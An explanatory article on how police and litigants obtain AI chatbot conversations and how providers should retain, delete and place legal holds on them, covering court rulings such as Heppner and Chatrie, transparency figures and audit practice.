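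OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to tell users about government demands for their data unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency. A user who knows about a demand can challenge it. In June 2026 Richard Kim, a former chief executive charged with defrauding investors, asked a Manhattan judge to block a demand for his ChatGPT records. The judge told OpenAI not to respond until she had ruled (Lee, 2026, *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege*). She then let the warrant stand but left Kim free to claim legal privilege over particular items later (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*).

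Police often don't need to ask the provider for chats, because they can read them on the suspect's phone. They generally need a warrant or the owner's consent to search it, and a defence lawyer quoted by TechSpot said "most people consent". One student accused of damaging 17 cars let officers search his phone. They found he had asked ChatGPT, "Is there any way they could know it was me". He later pleaded guilty.

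In a civil lawsuit, the opponent can demand relevant chats from the user in discovery. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) explains that people who can log in and export their chats probably have "control" of them, even though the provider stores them. One court ordered a man to consent to his email provider releasing his messages, and a court could order the same for chats.

An opponent who subpoenas the provider in a civil case will probably get only account data, because the Act has no exception that lets the provider disclose the text of chats in civil discovery. OpenAI (2026) accepts civil requests, but it notifies the user where it can and may object if the opponent hasn't first tried to get the data from the user.

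A provider can also disclose chats voluntarily if it believes someone is in danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI contacted the FBI after a Florida user repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. The user pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. OpenAI had made no such report before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

| Route | What it can reach | Is the user told? |
|---|---|---|
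| Warrant to the provider | Text and account data | Usually, unless the law forbids it |
| Subpoena to the provider from investigators | Account data | Usually, unless the law forbids it |
| Search of a phone or computer | Whatever the app shows or the device stores | Usually, because police take the device or ask for it |
| Discovery request to the user | Relevant text that the user can retrieve | Yes |
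| Civil subpoena to the provider | Probably only account data | Yes, where possible |
| Emergency disclosure | Text and account data | Perhaps only afterwards |

### Does the 1986 Act cover a chatbot?

The Act covers companies that let people send or receive electronic communications and companies that store or process data for the public. Whether it covers chatbots is open to dispute because the user isn't writing to another person. Pfefferkorn argues that this makes no difference. For more than 20 years, courts have treated the data that a browser exchanges with a website as communications, and search terms as the contents of those communications. By that reasoning, the Act protects both prompts and answers.

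Colorado Lawyer predicts that courts will agree but says there is no known reported decision directly on the question. A federal agent in Maine relied on the Act in a 2025 application for a warrant to OpenAI. Pfefferkorn considers this a sign that the government thinks the Act applies, but admits that the agent may have copied the wording from a template.

An opponent in a civil case has a much better chance of getting the text directly from the provider if the Act doesn't apply. If it does apply, the order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats in the copyright suit is harder to explain, because the Act has no express exception for a provider that is itself being sued.

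As written, the Act protects users less than OpenAI's policy does. It requires a warrant only for messages that a communications service has stored for 180 days or less. For older messages, or text held by a storage service, the government can use a subpoena or a lesser court order if it notifies the user. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), an appeals court held that obtaining email this way without a warrant was unconstitutional. Technology companies have generally insisted on a warrant for text ever since.

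The constitutional argument became stronger on 29 June 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States*. Police had used phone location data stored by Google to link a man to a robbery. The court held that obtaining the data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which generally requires a warrant. It rejected the argument that the man had given up his privacy by letting Google collect the data, and compared his location history to emails and documents that "a user reasonably views as his own".

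That comparison fits a chat history well, but the ruling is about location. Suarez and Mieczkowski therefore advise lawyers to rely on *Warshak* for the text of chats and use *Chatrie* to answer the claim that users give up their privacy by sharing that text with a company. But speakers on a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* warned that a court might find less privacy in a chat that passes through several agents or outside plug-ins, because more companies can see it.

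### Searching for whoever typed a prompt

In the Maine case, investigators didn't know who the suspect was, so they asked OpenAI to find the account behind a particular exchange. Pfefferkorn points out that a company that can find one such account could probably also list everyone who typed a given prompt. OpenAI's policy requires police to identify the account "unambiguously", which should rule out such lists. But Stanford CIS (2025) asked how the company would apply the rule and how far back it could search.

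This kind of request can spread quickly. Google received its first warrant for data on everyone near a crime scene in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved location histories from its servers to users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer these warrants. The U.S. Supreme Court left a lower court to decide whether one such warrant, in *Chatrie*, was valid.

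Keeping chats longer exposes more of a named suspect's text when police ask for that person's chats, and more of everyone's text when police search all users' chats for a particular prompt. Short retention therefore also protects people the police had no reason to suspect.

### The route to a European user's chats

OpenAI's Irish subsidiary serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. It requires an order authorised by an Irish judge even for account data, which US investigators can get with a subpoena. Police elsewhere normally have to go through mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to obtain the evidence. This can easily take longer than 30 days, so a deleted chat that wasn't flagged may be gone unless someone has it preserved first.

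The EU adopted its e-Evidence Regulation in 2023 to speed up cross-border requests for data, and it applies from August 2026. A court in one member state can order a provider in another to hand over data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. The regulation covers communications services and services for which storing users' data is a defining feature, so lawyers may argue about whether it covers chatbots.

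### How often governments ask

The compliance figures below come from OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for late 2025, the company's equivalent report for late 2024, and Anthropic's *Government Requests Report*.

| Provider and period | Request | Received | Data disclosed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | Text | 13 | 10 | 77% |
| | Account data | 57 | 43 | 75% |
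| | Emergency | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | Text | 75 | 62 | 83% |
| | Account data | 224 | 146 | 65% |
| | Emergency | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | Text | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| | Account data | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| | Emergency | 0 | 0 | – |

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 requests for text, 620 for account data and 28 in emergencies, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Requests for text had almost doubled in six months.

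In late 2025 OpenAI still disclosed text from only 84 accounts, fewer than one in ten million of its users. That count excludes US national security demands, which companies may report only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range for the same period was 0 to 249 accounts, so the government could have obtained text from several times as many accounts as the 84 reported.

The reports also don't separate requests that a company refused from those for which it had nothing to hand over. Counting them separately would help in judging a retention policy. The privacy service Proton VPN is an extreme example of a company with nothing to hand over. CyberInsider reports that it has received 458 binding orders since 2017 and disclosed nothing, because it doesn't keep logs that would identify users.

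Providers' figures don't include chats taken from phones or produced in civil lawsuits. According to TechSpot, The Washington Post looked for these in August 2026 and found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years. The real number is probably higher because much of the evidence in investigations and lawsuits never becomes public.

In civil cases, discovery requests can reach far into someone's private life. When a teenager sued four social media companies over harm to his mental health, the companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. In one chat, he had asked what his father meant by a remark about a possible million-dollar settlement. His lawyer says the messages didn't affect the outcome. In another case, a salesman had asked ChatGPT whether deleted emails could be recovered, including through a subpoena. His former employer argued that he was trying to hide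 evidence, and a judge ordered him to pay some of the employer's legal fees.

### Notes written with Claude: *United States v. Heppner*

Even someone with a valid warrant or discovery request can't normally use privileged material. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit, so one side can't simply read the other's strategy.

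Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a fraud investigation. He used Claude to write roughly 31 documents outlining possible defences, and later shared their contents with his lawyers. The FBI found the documents when it searched his home in November. Prosecutors asked for a ruling that they could read them, and the court agreed in *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026).

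Rakoff gave three reasons for rejecting attorney-client privilege:

1. Claude is not a lawyer, so these were not communications between a client and a lawyer.
2. The chats were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and disclose them to others, including government authorities.
3. Heppner did not use Claude for the purpose of obtaining legal advice. Because he acted on his own initiative, what mattered was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, which says it can't give any. The judge called this a closer question and said that if his lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent.

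The documents were not work product either, because Heppner wrote them on his own initiative and they didn't reveal his lawyers' strategy at the time.

The second reason is the weakest. Lawyers and clients exchange privileged emails every day, even though email companies also reserve the right to disclose messages to the authorities. Rakoff also supported this reason by citing Stein's view that users have little privacy interest in chats that a provider keeps in the normal course of business. A customer whose contract rules out both storage and training would have a better claim to confidentiality. Morgan Lewis' *When AI Meets Privilege* (2026) notes that the ruling doesn't address private AI tools set up by a legal department.

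Heppner relied on a rule that lets defendants withhold their own defence notes in pretrial discovery. The rule didn't help him because agents had seized the notes under a warrant. Faster deletion by Anthropic wouldn't have helped either, because the seized copies were in his house.

### Rulings that protected prompts

On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, a federal judge in Detroit reached a different result in an employment case, *Warner v. Gilbarco* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2026). Sohyon Warner was representing herself, and the companies she was suing asked for everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. The judge refused because they had asked too late and the material wasn't discoverable. He added that even if it were discoverable, it would be protected as work product.

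Disclosure ends work-product protection only if the material goes to an opponent or is likely to reach one. The companies argued that Warner had lost that protection by using ChatGPT, but the judge wrote that AI programs are "tools, not persons".

In two copyright cases, a federal court in California has protected prompts written by lawyers. The four rulings compare as follows:

| Case | Who wrote the prompts | Result |
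|---|---|---|
| *Heppner* | A defendant with lawyers, acting on his own | Not protected |
| *Warner* | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Protected as work product |
| *Tremblay v. OpenAI* | The plaintiffs' lawyers | Protected, except those used in the complaint |
| *Concord v. Anthropic* | The plaintiffs' lawyers | Protected, except those used in the complaint |

The rulings in *Heppner* and *Warner* differ mostly because of who did the work and which rule applied. The federal civil rule expressly protects material prepared by "another party or its representative", so Warner's own notes qualified. In *Heppner*, a criminal case, Judge Rakoff treated the work-product doctrine as protection for lawyers' thinking. The cases also involved different waiver tests, since telling almost any outsider can end attorney-client privilege but not work-product protection.

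Rakoff rejected an earlier civil ruling from his own district that had protected a party's own material. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls his decision on work product surprising, while the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends it. Oddly, the two decisions together may protect notes that someone without a lawyer writes with a chatbot, but not the notes of someone who has a lawyer and doesn't ask them first.

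A jury convicted Heppner in May of securities fraud, wire fraud and other charges. No appeals court ruling on his chats appears to be public as of early December 2026. *Chatrie*, decided four months after his case, makes it harder to argue that users give up all privacy by sharing text with a company. But it concerns searches, not privilege, and doesn't affect the point that Claude isn't a lawyer.

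### The proposal for an AI privilege

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned in July 2025 that people use ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach without the confidentiality that a professional would owe them. He has called for stronger legal protection for such conversations. The law protects what people tell lawyers and therapists because people who are afraid to speak openly can't get good help. A similar argument applies to chatbots, since many people now bring them the same problems. Some do so because they can't afford a professional, so the present rules leave poorer people with less protection.

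The main objection to a privilege for AI chats is that a provider isn't a professional with duties to the user. In *Heppner*, Rakoff quoted the law professor Ira Robbins, who argues that privileges require "a trusting human relationship" with someone such as a licensed professional. A lawyer can be disbarred for revealing a client's secrets, while a provider can rewrite its privacy policy. A legislature could partly meet this objection by imposing duties on providers in return for the privilege, such as a duty not to train on protected chats or let contractors read them.

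An AI privilege could also protect the provider from scrutiny. In the Raine case, the chats are the main evidence of what ChatGPT told a teenager before his death. If the privilege belonged to the user, as it belongs to a lawyer's client or a therapist's patient, the family could probably waive it and still sue. But in the copyright suits, the evidence is in the chats of people who aren't part of the case, so OpenAI could cite their privilege to withhold evidence about its own product. Lawmakers could prevent this by letting courts order a provider to hand over properly de-identified chats when it is the defendant.

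A privilege would also keep some evidence from police, though probably not in the most dangerous cases. Attorney-client privilege doesn't cover advice sought to commit a crime, and many US states require or allow therapists to warn potential victims. If a privilege for AI chats had similar exceptions, OpenAI could still have reported the Florida user.

Courts have not recognised an AI privilege, but federal judges could, because they can develop privileges case by case. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the Supreme Court recognised one for psychotherapists after every state had adopted some version of it. There is no such consensus about chatbots. Congress has struggled to pass even a less ambitious protection, a warrant requirement for all stored messages, whatever their age. The House passed bills to do this in 2016 and 2017, but the Senate passed neither.

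Writing that warrant rule into law for chats would be a better first step than creating a general privilege. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that the Constitution already requires a warrant. A statute would make the rule clear for every provider and still let police get evidence when they have good grounds.

### What remains when the request arrives

Suppose someone types an incriminating question on 1 March, no classifier flags it, and investigators first hear about it on 1 June. The provider erases deleted chats after 30 days and keeps metadata for six months.

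| Route | If the user kept the chat | If the user deleted it on 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant to the provider | The full conversation | Metadata, but no text |
| Subpoena for account data | Account details | Account details |
| Search of the phone | The conversation in the app | Only screenshots, exports or other local copies |
| Discovery request | The conversation | Only copies the user still has |

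Emergency disclosures depend less on the retention window, because they usually concern something a user has typed recently.

If police act before a chat is permanently erased, they can send a preservation request to have it kept for 90 days while they get a warrant. Anthropic received seven of these requests in late 2025, covering 29 accounts. In the example, a request sent by about 30 March could have saved the deleted chat, but 1 June would have been too late.

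A provider that wants to limit what police and opponents can find has to keep saved chats, as well as safety logs, for less time. It could delete saved chats by default after a set period, as Google does after 18 months, and let users keep the ones they need.

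## Carrying out deletion and legal holds, and proving it

A provider that promises to delete chats after 30 days has to find every copy, including those in backups. In 2025, 32 European data protection authorities examined how organisations erase personal data, and 764 organisations responded. Half of the authorities that reported back had concerns about backups, according to the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Many organisations had no specific procedure for removing a person's data from backups.

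### The deletion routine

1. Tag. When software creates a record, it adds the account, the purpose and an expiry date. A copy for another purpose gets its own tag.
2. Delete from live systems. A daily job removes every record that has expired, unless the record is under a legal hold or in an open safety case.
3. Let backups age out. Each backup has a fixed life, after which the system overwrites it.
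4. Destroy the encryption keys. Any copy that remains in a backup is then unreadable.
5. Log the deletion. The entry gives the record's number, the rule, the time and the systems involved, but none of the text.
6. Check a sample. Someone outside the team that runs the job searches for records that should be gone.

Backups add to the retention period. If a provider keeps backups for 14 days, a chat it deletes from its live systems on day 30 survives in them until day 44. To keep a promise of 30 days in total, the provider must delete the live copy on day 16 or make the backup unreadable on day 30. Restoring a backup after a failure also brings deleted chats back, so the EDPB wants organisations to track erasure requests and reapply them to the restored system.

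Destroying encryption keys solves most of the problem of deleting data from backups. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, defines sanitisation as making access to data infeasible "for a given level of effort". Destroying the key can achieve this without anyone touching the backup, but the method fails if a backup also contains the key. A provider could give each saved chat its own key and encrypt each account's safety log with a new key every day. It could then erase one person's text without affecting anyone else's.

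Sampling finds large failures more easily than small ones. If 1% of expired records remain undeleted, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 0.1% remain, the chance is only 26%. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that smaller failure would still leave 2.5 million undeleted each day. The provider should also plant invented chats containing a unique phrase, then search every system for the phrase after the chats expire. This can reveal a copy in a system nobody had thought to sample.

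### Where copies survive

| Copy | Why the daily job can miss it | What the provider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Cache or search index | Separate software builds it from the main database | Give it a shorter life than the log |
| Analytics table | An analyst copied text into it for a report | Allow only counts, or carry over the original expiry date |
| Contractor's system | The job can't run there | Let contractors read chats only on the provider's own system |
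| Training set | The chat no longer has an account number | Delete the whole set on a fixed date |
| Connected outside tool | The tool's owner sets its own retention period | Send a deletion request, and tell the user if the tool doesn't accept one |

A trained model is harder to correct than any of these. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, OpenAI told Canadian regulators that it can't currently make a model unlearn one person's information. Instead, it blocks the information from ChatGPT's answers and filters it out of later training, but only if it can verify that the information relates uniquely to the person asking, which is often impossible.

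### Running a legal hold without freezing everything

The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Legal Holds, Second Edition* (2019), by a US legal research institute, is a standard guide to preserving evidence. It was written for companies whose employees hold the relevant documents, but most of its advice also works for a store of chats:

1. Define the scope. Lawyers write down the claim, the accounts, the dates and the kinds of record that matter.
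2. Pause and copy. Engineers stop deletion for that material, copy it to a separate store and then let the daily job resume.
3. Restrict readers. Only named people working on the case can open the store, and the system logs each visit.
4. Tell people. The engineers who control deletion and any contractors with copies need instructions, and users need to know that the provider has suspended their right to delete.
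5. Review at fixed dates. Lawyers check whether the claim has narrowed and whether the hold is still necessary.
6. Release and delete. After checking that no other hold covers the material, the provider deletes it and tells everyone who received the original notice.

Copying chats under a legal hold to a separate store is usually safer than preserving them in place, because the provider doesn't have to keep adding exceptions to a job that deletes millions of records a day. But the second store can also leak, and The Sedona Conference notes that an organisation can often preserve material where it is. Backups rarely need to be held unless they contain the only copy of something important.

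The provider should also record who started the hold, what triggered it and why its lawyers chose that scope. US courts expect reasonable steps, not perfection, and these records are the best evidence that the provider took such steps. Arguing about them years later can be expensive, as the dispute over OpenAI's deleted logs shows.

### Four events under the imaginary provider's schedule

In these examples, the provider destroys the key to a saved chat within seven days of the user's deletion. The safety copy expires 30 days after the exchange.

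Suppose a user in France asks the provider on 20 March 2027 to erase everything it has about her. Her history contains two unflagged chats, from 10 January and 10 March. The safety copy of the January chat expired on 9 February, and the March copy is due to expire on 9 April. The provider should destroy the keys to both saved chats by 27 March, pass the request to any contractor with a copy, and answer her by 20 April.

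The provider could let the remaining safety copy expire on 9 April and allow only software to read it until then. If it erased the copy immediately on request, an attacker could destroy evidence by filing a request after every attack. But the GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay", so the provider must be able to justify even this short wait. It must also erase the scores and metadata from March, which it would normally keep until 10 September, or give her a specific reason for keeping them.

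For example, a user's chat from 1 March 2027 might be due to expire on 31 March. On 30 March, an updated classifier rescans the stored text and flags it, which takes the account past the threshold for review. The software must suspend deletion immediately, because the text might otherwise be gone before a reviewer sees the alert. It then copies the account's text from 28 February onwards into a case file, where the flagged chat can stay until 30 May. If staff confirm a serious violation on 12 April, the provider can keep the evidence until 12 April 2029. If they clear the account, the provider deletes the case file that day.

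If the account had stayed below the threshold, the schedule would have kept only the flagged text, and the rest of the conversation would have expired on 31 March. The provider should therefore amend the schedule to keep the whole conversation whenever it keeps a flagged exchange.

On 1 June 2027, a US court orders the provider to preserve chats that reproduce a certain publisher's articles. The safety store goes back to 2 May, and saved histories and research copies may go back much further. The provider pauses deletion on all of them that day, agrees on a search method with the publisher and copies the matches to a separate store by 8 June. By then, the safety store has grown from 30 days of text to at most 37. Ordinary deletion then resumes, but the software checks each chat for matches before destroying its key. Lawyers review the hold on 30 August and every 90 days after that.

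If the order covered every deleted chat, as the 2025 order against OpenAI did, the provider couldn't resume deletion on its own judgment. It would have to keep everything while asking the court to narrow the order.

**A warrant for a deleted chat.** A user deletes a chat on 10 September 2027, and police serve a warrant for it on 20 September. The provider had destroyed the key to the saved copy by 17 September, so whether it can still produce the chat depends on when the user wrote it. If the user wrote it on 1 September, the safety copy still exists and would expire on 1 October. The provider must preserve that copy at once, check that the warrant is valid and covers it, hand it over if so, and tell the user unless the law forbids it.

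If the user wrote the chat on 1 July, the safety copy expired on 31 July and no text remains in the ordinary stores. The provider keeps the metadata until 1 January 2028 and must hand it over if the warrant covers it. Before replying that it has no text, the provider must also search its case files and legal holds. A provider that took 30 days to erase deleted chats could still have had the July chat until 10 October.

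### Enforcement when companies kept too much

The clearest precedent is the US case over Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Alexa saved each request as a sound file and a written transcript. According to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, when parents asked Amazon to delete their children's recordings, it deleted files from some databases but kept transcripts in others. Amazon also kept children's recordings indefinitely by default, although US law lets companies keep data from children under 13 only for as long as reasonably necessary.

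Amazon was slow to fix a similar failure with location data. The FTC says the company discovered the problem in early 2018, first took corrective action in September 2019 and did not have it fully under control until early 2022. For at least a year, 30,000 employees had access to users' voice recordings, many of whom had no business need for it.

In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle the case. The FTC announced that the proposed order also barred Amazon from building or improving products with data that customers had asked it to delete. The claims remain allegations because Amazon settled before a trial. But a chatbot provider could easily make the mistake they describe by deleting the chat a user can see and forgetting the copy that a product team uses.

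Recent actions against chatbot providers have mostly concerned other failings. In April 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. The National Center for Personal Data Protection's *Administrative fine of 5 million euros* lists breaches of the GDPR's general principles and rules on legal bases, transparency and design, but does not single out storage. Luka has challenged the decision in court.

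In July 2026, the same authority fined Character.AI €158,000. The articles listed in Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* cover matters such as informing users, assessing risks and appointing a representative in the EU, but not the limit on storage.

The Canadian findings against OpenAI are more relevant, since the regulators criticised the company for having no retention policy. But the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) explains that the federal commissioner can only make recommendations. The provincial regulators can issue orders.

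No public decision appears to have penalised a chatbot provider specifically for keeping chats longer than it promised. The lack of such decisions is weak evidence that providers delete on time, because users can't see any copies that remain.

### What an auditor can look for

| Sign of failure | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| More text is kept under exceptions than under the rule | The age of every record in the safety store, and the reason for each late one |
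| A legal hold has no end date or review date | The claim behind it and the notes from the last review |
| Reviewers can open chats without leaving a log entry | A test in which a reviewer opens a planted chat |
| The provider refuses nearly all erasure requests, or can't count its refusals | A sample of refusals with written reasons |
| Every kind of record has the same long period | The purpose that justifies the period for each kind |
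| "Anonymised" chats have only had their names masked | An attempt to identify the users |
| The deletion log shows no errors for years | The job's original output and a search for planted chats |

The EDPB reports several of these problems in ordinary organisations. Some rejected an extremely high share of erasure requests, and others couldn't say how many they had rejected. One organisation applied its longest retention period to all its activities.

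An auditor can estimate how many exceptions to expect. If classifiers flag 2% of text and the provider keeps it for 90 days instead of 30, about 4% of the text in the safety store should be more than 30 days old. Case files would raise that figure somewhat. If half the text is older than 30 days, either the deletion job is failing or the exceptions are far too broad.

### What a SOC 2 report tests

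Business customers can rarely make these checks themselves. Many rely on a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines a company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Only the security criteria are compulsory, according to Linford & Company's *Confidentiality Trust Services Criteria in a SOC 2*. The privacy criteria, which cover how a company retains and disposes of personal information, are optional, so a provider can have a clean report without having been tested against them.

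Even a report that covers privacy doesn't establish whether the retention period is reasonable. Under the AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), controls should give "reasonable assurance" that a company will achieve its own objectives. A provider can meet that standard whether it aims to delete chats after 30 days or after seven years.

A customer should ask for a Type 2 report, which covers whether controls worked over a period of months, because a Type 1 report covers only their design on a particular date. The customer should check that the report includes the privacy criteria and the safety store, and read about any failures the accountant found. If the report excludes outside suppliers, the customer needs separate evidence from the cloud companies and contractors that hold copies of its chats.
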